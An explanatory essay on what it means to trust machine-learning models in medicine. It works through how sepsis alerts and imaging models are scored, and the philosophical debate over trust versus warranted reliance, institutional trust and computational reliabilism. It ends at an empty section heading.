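# Trustworthy machine learning in medicine: what it should mean and whether it can be achieved

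## Learned models in medicine and how they are scored

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules that someone wrote. In medicine, the data are mostly records of past patients, including scans, laboratory results, notes and eventual diagnoses. The fitted program turns a new patient's data into an output, such as a probability of disease or a paragraph of advice. Statisticians have long built simple learned models, such as formulas that estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease. Newer models can contain millions of adjustable numbers.

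Three examples show the range of learned models in medicine. A hospital sepsis alert checks a patient's electronic record at short intervals and warns staff when the patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. An AI mammogram reader scores X-ray images of the breast by how suspicious they look for cancer. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text and answers in text. Doctors and patients now ask LLMs for medical advice.

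All of these are in wide use. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the second version of Epic Systems' sepsis alert, according to a count by the records company that Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Of the 1,300 or so AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, 1,039 are for medical imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Growth has been fastest in tools that answer questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes one platform for clinicians, OpenEvidence, which grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. In the American Medical Association's *2026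 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered. While 39% used AI for summaries of research, only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Nearly half of American adults do not know whether AI has played a part in their care, as Mukherjee reported in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (2026).

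### From examples to a tested model

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure for training a model, which can be illustrated with a model that reads mammograms. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Here the input is the images from one screening visit, and the label is cancer or no cancer, based on later biopsy and follow-up. Developers then choose a form for the model, often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out more or less random, so the outputs are useless at first.

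Training means changing the weights. A formula called the loss function measures how far the output for an example is from its label. If a woman with cancer is labelled 1, the squared loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 for an output of 0.3 but only 0.01 for an output of 0.9. The learning algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the average loss over the training examples, makes the change, and repeats this many times. No one tells the program what a tumour looks like, so anything in the images that helps to lower the loss can affect the weights, whether or not a radiologist would think it relevant.

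Other learned models differ inside but follow the same outline. The current Epic sepsis alert adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. An LLM first learns to predict the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the labels. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back some examples, called the test set, and run the trained model on those. They usually accept the model if it does well, and otherwise adjust the settings and train again. Repeating this often enough with the same test set will make the final score look better than it should.

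A good result on held-out examples is useful, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The test examples normally come from the same population as the training examples, and Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, would read such results as upper bounds that hold under ideal conditions. They also point out that specialists looking at the same scan or tissue slide often disagree. A model trained on one expert's labels therefore inherits that expert's errors, and a test against the same expert's labels will not reveal them.

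For sepsis, for example, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic when the record showed a body-fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a marked worsening of organ function, all within set time windows. This is a recognised clinical definition, but if nobody suspects a patient's infection or orders a culture, the patient does not count as septic, and an alert that caught the infection would count as a false alarm.

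### One alert and a thousand patients

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. The alert's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 60%, so it flags 24 of the 40 septic patients and misses 16. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, is 83%, so it raises a false alarm for about 163 of the other 960 patients and does not flag the remaining 797 or so.

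| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| No alert | 16 | 797 | 813 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, though Wong and colleagues measured nearly the same rates at the University of Michigan.

A nurse who sees the alert go off does not know which column the patient belongs to. She knows the row. There are 187 alerts in it and 24 of them are right, which is about 13%. This is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, put the difference in terms of time: sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows yet when the alert sounds, and look back, whereas PPV starts from the alert and looks forward. In symbols, with *p* for the share of patients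 who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Here that is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.163), or 0.13.

A sepsis alert can be useful even if it is wrong seven times out of eight. A patient's chance of having sepsis is 4% before any alert, 13% after one, and 2% if there is none. If the alert prompts a nurse to spend two minutes at the bedside, the increase from 4% to 13% may well justify the visit. If it leads straight to strong antibiotics, the 163 false alarms become a more serious concern. In either case, the alert misses 16 patients with sepsis, who may be worse off if staff have come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

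*Accuracy*, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, hides most of this. The alert classifies 24 + 797 = 821 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 82%. A program that never raises an alert would score higher, at 96%, because it is right about all 960 patients without sepsis, even though it misses all 40 who have it. The rarer the condition, the higher the accuracy of such a program. Accuracy also treats a missed case of sepsis and a needless check as equally bad, which hardly any doctor would.

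PPV also depends on how common the condition is where the model is used. If the invented sepsis alert kept the same sensitivity and specificity in an intensive care unit where 200 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, 120 alerts would be right and 136 wrong, a PPV of 47%. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 have it, 6 would be right and 168 wrong, a PPV of 3%. Van Calster and colleagues work through a real case, a model called ADNEX that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, it flagged 578, and 414 of those flags were correct. Its specificity was only 64%, well below the sepsis alert's, yet its PPV was 72%, mostly because nearly half the women had cancer. Anyone quoting a PPV should therefore also report how common the condition was. Even then, the PPV may not hold elsewhere, since sensitivity and specificity can themselves shift with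 the mix of patients.

### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

Most medical models produce a number, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. The Epic alert computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and warns staff when it passes a level the hospital has chosen. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but produces more false alarms, so one model can have many pairs of sensitivity and specificity. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which is a medical and moral judgement that data alone cannot settle. For ADNEX, experts often recommend extensive surgery once the probability of malignancy reaches 10%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this means surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

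Researchers usually report the *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to describe a model without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented hospital, there are 40 × 960 = 38,400 possible pairs of one septic patient and one without sepsis. An AUROC of 0.82 would mean that the septic patient has the higher score in about 31,500 of them.

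Researchers disagree about how much weight the AUROC deserves. Cabitza and colleagues consider it misleading for choosing between models because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. They would rather compute it only across the range that matters in practice. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that it is misleading. In their view it measures only ranking, and restricting it to part of the curve takes away its clear meaning. The two views have much the same practical implication, since Van Calster and colleagues also hold that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Measuring usefulness requires accounting for the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

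A model can also rank patients well but give them the wrong probabilities. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then have a stated risk below 1%. This would destroy the model's *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, of every 100 patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 10 have the condition or go on to develop it.

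Models with nearly equal AUROCs can differ greatly in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. A health service that chose by AUROC alone would have used NICE Framingham and selected nearly twice as many men for treatment. Developers can check calibration, and often correct it, if they have data on enough patients from the place where the model will be used.

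All of these scores require an output that someone can check against a known answer, such as a sepsis alert or a mammogram reading. To score an LLM's paragraph of advice, evaluators must first decide what to count, such as whether the advice would send a person with symptoms of a heart attack to emergency care. Sensitivity and specificity then apply to the decision to refer, as they would to any alert, but they don't measure the rest of the paragraph or whether the reader understood it.

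### Opacity and the question it raises

One can compute all of these scores without knowing how the model reaches its outputs, and usually nobody can explain that in much detail. A model is called *opaque* when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up, treated opacity as relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone who, because of the kind of creature they are, cannot know all the elements of it that matter for judging the result. On this definition, a model could be opaque to a nurse and transparent to its designer, or opaque to everyone.

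*How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scores, distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training among the people affected, and the nature and scale of the algorithms themselves. Each calls for a different remedy. For example, Epic's first sepsis alert was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient. A statistician who has the weights can read them one by one, so the main barrier for outsiders is that the model is proprietary, and disclosure would remove that barrier.

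With a large neural network, disclosure explains much less. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, point out that a diagnostic model often has millions of weights, far more than anyone can hold in mind, so examining them would not tell a doctor why a particular image got a high score. It is just as hard to trace how the weights came about, because small changes in the training data, or even in the order of the examples, can lead to a different final model. Stein and Raidl add the random starting weights and the feedback in training, where each adjustment depends on the results of earlier ones. They argue that removing these features would fundamentally change how such models learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent. If they are right, requiring a full account of a model before using it could rule out its use altogether.

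A nurse looking at an alert, or a patient reading a chatbot's advice, therefore has the output and perhaps a few scores measured somewhere else, but no way to retrace the steps that led to the output. Hatherley and colleagues report the view that clinicians who cannot understand the reasoning behind a recommendation are not justified in accepting it. They themselves think that information about a model's reliability can supply some of the justification. What evidence would entitle a clinician or a patient to act on the output, and does it have to include an account of how the model works?

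## What it could mean to trust a model

Two nurses can agree on all the facts about a sepsis alert, including its false-alarm rate, and still disagree about whether it deserves trust, because they mean different things by the word. One may mean only that the alert usually works. The other may think of trust as something one gives a colleague, and find it odd to speak of trusting a program. Until they agree on what trust means, they cannot say what the evidence about the alert would have to show.

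The same disagreement appears in the academic literature. In 2019 a European Commission expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes as an important cue for the debate. Some philosophers replied that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense.

### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform as expected. Most philosophers who write about trust think that trust involves more than reliance, a distinction that owes much to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. In Baier's view, they have stopped relying on other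 people's good will. Someone who trusts accepts being vulnerable to another person's ill will without expecting any. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular routine as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will.

Many later writers held that you trust someone only if you could feel betrayed by them, and otherwise merely rely on them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this misreads Baier, who wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". A climbing partner who drops the rope has let you down, but betrayal requires a breach of loyalty. The essay counts trust in experts among the kinds that carry no risk of betrayal. A woman whose radiologist misses a tumour through an honest mistake trusted him, and he did not betray her. Nobody could sensibly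 feel betrayed by an AI mammogram reader either, but that does not prove that trust in it is impossible. A fairer test is whether it could let anyone down. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits, but he would not have let them down by oversleeping.

Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment rather than good will, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts her view with accounts like Baier's. On her account, you trust a colleague to do something when you think she is committed to doing it and you count on her to do it. You distrust her when you think she is committed but do not count on her. Suppose instead that a colleague regularly misjudges how much lunch she needs, and you come to rely on eating what she leaves. Neither trust nor distrust fits this case, because she never undertook to feed you, and you have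 no complaint on the day she finishes it herself. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) explains that commitments need not be spoken, since a parent has one towards a child simply by being a parent.

On Hawley's account, patients can trust a surgeon who feels nothing for them but takes her professional duty seriously, whereas on Baier's they may only be relying on her. On both accounts, a sepsis alert seems to be something we rely on rather than trust, like Kant's routine or the leftover lunch, because it has neither good will nor commitments.

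### Hatherley's argument

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, builds an argument on this contrast. It concerns trust between individuals, and he leaves trust in institutions aside. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Trusting someone to do something is more than relying on them to do it.
2. Trust also requires the right motives in the trusted person, such as good will, or an obligation that they would be to blame for failing to meet.
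3. An AI system has no motives.
4. An AI system cannot bear obligations or deserve blame.
5. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and the system can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Hatherley therefore prefers the term "reliable AI". He also warns that if AI systems come to outperform doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will end up depending on something they cannot trust.

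To show that trust is more than reliance, he compares two people. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to Dr Smith, his GP of 15 years, confident that she will help. It would be strange to say that Stan trusts Jane. But the comparison is imperfect, because Stan also means Jane harm and she does not know that he is relying on her. Kant's neighbours are a better example of reliance without trust, since they wished him no ill.

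But this shows only that one common sense of "trust" goes beyond reliance. People also say they trust their computers. Hatherley quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who suggested that trust might mean no more than confidence in a model's performance, in which case a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy. The burglar example gives us no reason to think that Lipton is misusing the word.

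### The "extra factor"

Trust adds something to reliance that is harder to define. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call it the "extra factor" and find little agreement about what it is. On affective accounts, it is good will, as when a friend keeps your secret because she cares about you and not because she fears trouble. On normative accounts, it is an expectation that the other person *ought* to do what you have entrusted to them. Hatherley covers both, and his argument also extends easily to Hawley's account, because an algorithm "holds no commitments and answers for nothing" (*When the Algorithm Speaks First*).

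He does not discuss rational-choice accounts, on which you trust someone when you calculate that they are likely enough to do what you want. A machine could meet that standard. Critics reply that these accounts describe reliance rather than trust, since they cannot explain why people resent a negligent doctor but not a dead light bulb.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues try to distinguish trust from reliance without appealing to motives or duties. Durán and Pozzi illustrate Ferrario and colleagues' account with a doctor who starts using a tool that recommends treatments. At first she checks how well it performs. After enough good results, she keeps using it but stops checking, and her reliance becomes what Ferrario and colleagues call simple trust. If she also believes the tool is trustworthy, she has the fuller kind, which they call paradigmatic trust. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability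 Contributes to Trust in AI*, use the same idea to make sense of the claim that explanations foster trust, by linking the reasons for thinking an AI trustworthy to the need to monitor it.

Durán and Pozzi doubt that this separates trust from reliance, because people rely on plenty of things without checking them. It also raises a practical worry, because a nurse may reasonably stop double-checking every sepsis alert only if somebody else in the hospital tracks how often the alerts are right. Her confidence then depends on that person's work as well as on the program.

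A bolder reply is that machines do have something like motives. *Intentional machines* (Starke and colleagues, 2022) argues that human intentions show up in AI systems through their design. Its model of trust combines reliability, competence and intentions. Durán and Pozzi report the analogy behind it, a type of Berlin door key that can't be taken out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps to enforce a rule, so in a minimal sense it is an agent. By the same reasoning, discriminatory results give people less reason to trust an AI system's intentions.

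It is hard to see how attributing intentions to a model helps a patient. If a sepsis alert works badly for some group of patients, the relevant intentions are those of the people who built it and put it on the ward. Chatbots are a slightly harder case, since an LLM can write that it is concerned about your symptoms. But it learned from text in which people express concern, so the sentence is weak evidence of a motive.

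### Who could be to blame?

Hatherley says that if an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Few of his critics dispute this. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, instead attacks the idea that trust creates obligations. In his example, Smith and his doctor, Jones, are both Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter, which he refuses. He trusts Jones not to tell his wife, an atheist, that the transfusion was an option. Jones welcomes this trust and stays silent, and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Jones had a moral obligation to stay silent.

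Many doctors would say that Jones did have a duty of confidentiality. But even if Mainz is right, Hatherley can drop the claim that trusting someone *creates* an obligation with little loss. He needs only the weaker claim that whatever we trust must be able to have obligations, wherever they come from, and this still excludes a sepsis alert. Hawley's account already has this form, with the commitment often coming from a role.

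Two other philosophers accept that machines have no obligations and assign them to people instead. Philip Nickel, whose view Durán and Pozzi discuss, thinks that doctors trust an AI system when they hand it some of their discretion, for instance by letting it estimate who will need intensive care after surgery. They expect it to work as it should, but its developers have the duty to make sure that it does. Margit Sutrop goes further and says that talk of trust in AI is really about trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns from data will do. Drug companies cannot foresee every side effect either, but they still have a duty to look for them.

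In another objection, Mainz accepts Hatherley's conclusion but asks why it matters. He says that criticising medical AI for not being trustworthy is like criticising a vintage sports car for not loving you back. In his view, people mostly care whether the outputs are accurate and consistent. Both writers quote Bjerring and Busch's sentence that a practitioner should align her verdicts with a source she knows to be more reliable. Hatherley thinks trusting relationships would be lost this way, while Mainz sees no loss.

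Who is right depends on how people use the tool. Hatherley accepts that an AI system used like a thermometer would change little, because patients would still trust the doctor who interprets it. A sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to check on a patient is similar. His worry is stronger when someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain without a clinician involved.

### Trusting the hospital

Ward nurses and patients rarely choose the models that affect them. For example, the hospital buys a sepsis alert, sets its threshold and decides what staff should do when it sounds. De Proost and Pozzi ask what makes an institution that uses a machine-learning system worthy or unworthy of trust. They take no side on whether anyone can trust the system itself.

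De Proost and Pozzi start from Hawley's account, though she did not want it applied to groups. She thought that for groups one could treat trustworthiness and reliability as the same thing. De Proost and Pozzi disagree, drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker. When someone arrives at an emergency department with a broken leg, staff treat them because the service has a commitment to give care and responds to people who depend on it. A hospital that fails to honor this commitment has done something worse than malfunction, and patients can rightly resent it.

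De Proost and Pozzi make two changes to Hawley's account of distrust so that it fits institutions. Hawley defined distrust partly as *not* relying on someone, but they allow that people can distrust an institution while relying on it, since a patient may thoroughly distrust the only hospital within reach and still have to rely on it. They also hold that people can justifiably distrust an institution that has made no commitment to them, if it should have made one.

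De Proost and Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, an American system that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Staff often trust such scores more than the patient's own account of the pain. Patients with a high score have no effective way to find out what produced it or to clear their records. Part of the problem is what De Proost and Pozzi call institutional opacity, the tendency of large organisations to become hard to understand or question from outside. This can happen even with a simple model. A statistician might be able to read every weight in a sepsis alert while a patient still could not find out who chose the threshold or whom to ask about it.

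The proposal gives patients somewhere to take a complaint, which a theory of trust in software does not, but it does not establish whether the software works. A hospital can be sincerely committed to its patients and still buy a poor model, particularly if it relies on the maker's test results. Its commitment therefore has to include finding out whether the model works.

### Being trusted and deserving it

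Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the other party. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the difference with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her. The opposite also happens when prejudice leads people to disbelieve someone who is honest and competent.

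Some definitions of trustworthy AI blur this difference. According to Mainz, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers an artificial agent trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Taken literally, this means a useless sepsis alert would become trustworthy if marketing convinced people that it worked.

People's trust can also rest on grounds that have little to do with the model. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports that good experiences of earlier care were a basis for trust in AI. One participant, Benjamin, mentioned a hernia operation, a new knee joint and treatment on his shoulder, each at a different institution. He has reason to think well of the staff, but a successful knee replacement is no evidence about how often software misreads a prostate sample. His trust in the software is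 only as well founded as the checks those staff have made on it.

A hospital that tries to increase trust in its AI without asking whether that trust is warranted therefore has the wrong goal. De Proost and Pozzi object to treating the distrust of marginalised patients as a defect to correct, because it may be a reasonable response to how institutions have treated them. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced trust and distrust* (2024), report a related fear among sceptics that companies will use the language of trust for "ethics washing", to look responsible without being so. The international panel behind *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed that only *warranted* trust is worth promoting. It minimally defined trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health care task.

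### Four meanings of "trustable"

Someone who calls a medical model trustworthy could mean at least four things. Suppose a hospital has bought a sepsis alert built on a large neural network. In its maker's tests, the alert was good at separating patients with sepsis from those without, but nobody, including the maker, can say why it flags one patient and not another.

The alert is trustable if "trustable" means *accurate*. But a test score only measures how well a model did on a certain set of patients, which isn't enough to decide what to do with its output. Durán and Pozzi give the extreme case of a neural network that reportedly told criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Even with that score, no judge should sentence anyone based on the network's output.

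If "trustworthy" means *explainable*, the alert fails. But a score that adds up five readable facts about the patient would count as trustworthy even if it missed most cases of sepsis. Durán and Pozzi make a similar point about skin cancer. Showing that a program called a mole a melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm does not establish that the classification is correct. An explanation might still be necessary for trust, though supporters of computational reliabilism deny this. They think that a process shown to be reliable can justify belief in its outputs.

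A third meaning is that the model is *reliable for a stated use*. No one can judge this until the hospital says what the alert is for. It might work well enough for deciding which patient a nurse should see next, but badly as a trigger for strong antibiotics. The maker's tests are not enough to show that the alert is reliable at the hospital, because its patients may differ from those in the tests.

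Finally, "trustworthy" could mean *backed by someone answerable*. The same program could then be trustworthy in one hospital and not in another. In the first, a named doctor reviews missed cases, can switch the alert off and will explain to a family what went wrong. In the second, the ward blames the IT department, which blames the supplier. A patient has good reason to prefer the first hospital, but an answerable doctor makes the alert better at detecting sepsis only by testing and correcting it beforehand.

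### Warranted reliance

One can avoid much of this confusion by keeping "trust" for people and institutions and asking whether reliance on a model is *warranted*, meaning that the available evidence justifies relying on it for a stated use. This respects Hatherley's distinction and emphasizes performance, as Mainz wants. If a hospital installs an untested alert and happens to get good results, its reliance on the alert was still unwarranted. A hospital that tested the alert carefully can be warranted in relying on it even if the alert misses a patient.

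Baier described trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, whatever his intentions. A claim that reliance on a program is warranted needs more than three parts. It should name the task, the patients, the users, the period and the evidence, because a change in any of them can make the claim false or unsupported even if the program stays the same.

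Whether a sepsis alert can be trusted depends on the task and the patients. An alert may be a good enough reason for a quick bedside check, but the system may miss so many cases that the absence of an alert is a poor reason to stop worrying about a patient. The same system is right far more often when it raises an alert in intensive care than on a ward where sepsis is rare. If the hospital had tested it only on adults, it would have no grounds for using it on children.

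An experienced nurse may know that most alerts are false and treat each one as a reason to check the patient, while a newly qualified colleague might take the same alert as a diagnosis. If the hospital showed the score to patients on their phones, it could predict little about their responses from its evidence about nurses.

Evidence can also go out of date. A laboratory may change how it measures something the model uses, doctors may start ordering tests earlier, or the product itself may change. Epic's second sepsis alert is a different kind of model from its first, so a hospital that tested only the first has no results for the second, even though both are called "the Epic sepsis alert". The claim also has to specify its evidence, or nobody can challenge it. "Validated" might mean tested on the maker's held-out records or tested for six months on the hospital's own wards.

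A usable claim might be that nurses on the adult medical wards may treat an alert as a reason to check the patient promptly, because in a six-month test on those wards 13% of alerts were right and the checks did not delay other care. The claim would expire with the next software version, or after a year if that comes first. People can dispute every part of this claim, for example by arguing that 13% is too low or that six months is too short. With a claim like "Our clinicians trust this model", they can dispute only whether the clinicians do trust it.

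The patient cannot examine any of this and may not know that the alert exists. She has to trust the hospital to have examined it for her, so a hospital that relies on a model without good evidence wrongs its patients even when the model happens to work.

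## Whether a track record is enough without an explanation

A hospital can judge a sepsis alert by how often it has been right and by why it flags the patients it does. With a large neural network, usually only the first is possible, and people who study medical AI disagree about whether that is enough. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) noted in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the US regulator had allowed onto the market used opaque models. If nobody may rely on a model without an explanation of it, those devices should not be in use.

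### The comparison with drugs

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine had already faced this problem with drugs, since doctors prescribe many drugs although nobody fully knows how they work. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, describe his comparison using three features. Knowledge about a drug is *associationist* because it links taking the drug to getting better, *atheoretic* because the link does not depend on a theory of the disease, and *opaque* because how the drug works in the body is often unknown. Learned models share these features. They pick up regularities instead of causes, use no explicit theory, and work in ways people cannot follow.

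Doctors can use such drugs because of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. A good trial can show that patients live longer on a drug even if nobody knows why. London wants people to judge models in the same way. Babic and colleagues add that many doctors know little even about the trials. These doctors prescribe a drug because the regulator approved it and other experts have scrutinised it, and most people consider that reasonable.

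This argument sets a higher standard than it may seem to. When Babic and colleagues wrote, most AI devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A company that defends an untested model by pointing to drugs with unknown mechanisms leaves out the clinical trials that justify using those drugs.

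Another difference from drugs, which Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that a model's performance can drop at a different hospital in the same city. With a drug, people often assume that the effect seen in a trial will carry over to ordinary care if the trial included enough patients of the relevant kinds. Grote mentions a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Cameras and record systems vary more from one hospital to the next than human bodies do, so we can probably learn less from one good trial of a model than from one good trial of a drug.

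### What drug research can teach

Ratti and Zuchowski still think the comparison is useful. Some analogies support predictions, as when Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that Mars might have living creatures because it resembled the Earth in several ways. Others suggest a method. After the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, which gave researchers an approach to try. Ratti and Zuchowski think London's comparison is of this second kind. The three shared features do not prove that trials will work as well for models as they do for drugs, but they are a reason to study how drug researchers cope with ignorance and to build something similar for models.

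London and Jonathan Kimmelman had earlier described drug research as a way of producing information. A molecule by itself treats nobody. It helps at certain doses, on a certain schedule, for certain patients, as measured by a certain outcome. Researchers vary these conditions until they know which work best and where the drug stops being useful. London and Kimmelman call the resulting body of information an *intervention ensemble*. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a *learning ensemble* for models, with three parts:

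- **Boundaries of reliability:** who should use the model, on what equipment, and where its training data came from.
- **Performance:** which scores the developers used and why, how the model did in different groups of patients, and how uncertain its outputs are.
- **Function:** what the output is for, and what evidence there is that it can serve that purpose.

A model might have *ensemble-reliability*, which means it gives good outputs where its developers built it, but lack *use-reliability*, which means it gives good outputs in a new place. The documentation is meant to help with both. A hospital that knows the original conditions can compare them with its own, much as a doctor checks whether a patient resembles the people for whom a drug worked.

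Ratti and Zuchowski say that neither the exact methods of drug research nor the intervention ensemble can be applied to machine learning unchanged. Unlike a tablet, a machine learning system can have a display that a nurse might misread, exist in different software versions, and change as it learns from new patients. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore take the contents of the learning ensemble from reporting guidelines for medical AI rather than pharmacology.

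One of their cases shows why the third part matters. In 2020 a team studying 32 types of cancer reported that a model could tell tumours from normal tissue by traces of microbes in the DNA, with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. In 2023 other researchers showed that these signatures were errors in the data. Databases of microbes contain a lot of mislabelled human DNA, and the first team had probably counted human sequences as microbial. A microbiologist could have become suspicious just by reading the list of microbes the model picked out, because many had no known connection with human disease and some came from extreme environments where no human lives.

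Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that transparency is redundant, because one can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. Their own case suggests a weaker conclusion. The microbiologist did not need to understand the whole model, but she did need to know which microbes it was using, which is a partial explanation. Ratti and Zuchowski also include explanation tools in the performance part of the learning ensemble, to catch failures.

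### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general theory, *computational reliabilism*. According to this view, a person is justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process. They imagine an opaque program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the program is reliable. Four kinds of evidence, which Durán first described with Nico Formanek for computer simulations, can show that it is:

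- **Verification and validation:** the results agree with known solutions and with real-world data.
- **Robustness analysis:** the results reflect the core of the model and not some accident of how its developers built it.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations:** the developers used methods that have worked before and avoided ones that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** people who know the field have judged the system and its results.

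Durán and Jongsma suggest transparency as a further indicator. At one point they call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

Durán's later paper *Beyond transparency* groups the indicators into three types: technical performance, links to established science, and scrutiny by the wider community. He illustrates the last with BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could expose some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, to other viruses. The team behind the proposal largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported its original idea. The debate gave everyone better grounds for judging the proposal. A track record in Durán's sense therefore includes links to established science and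 scrutiny by other researchers, as well as how often the system is right.

The theory is less clear about how good the record has to be. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. The program that never raises a sepsis alert would pass this test, and a useful alert that is usually wrong would fail it. Grote similarly objects that the 2021 paper defines a reliable system by comparing it with an unreliable one, so a model could count as reliable for being slightly better than a poor predecessor. Durán admits that he has not worked out how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

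He and Jongsma also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. For the baby's safety, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can believe the program and still choose differently, because a track record of accurate predictions doesn't determine which risk to take.

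### One patient, many classes

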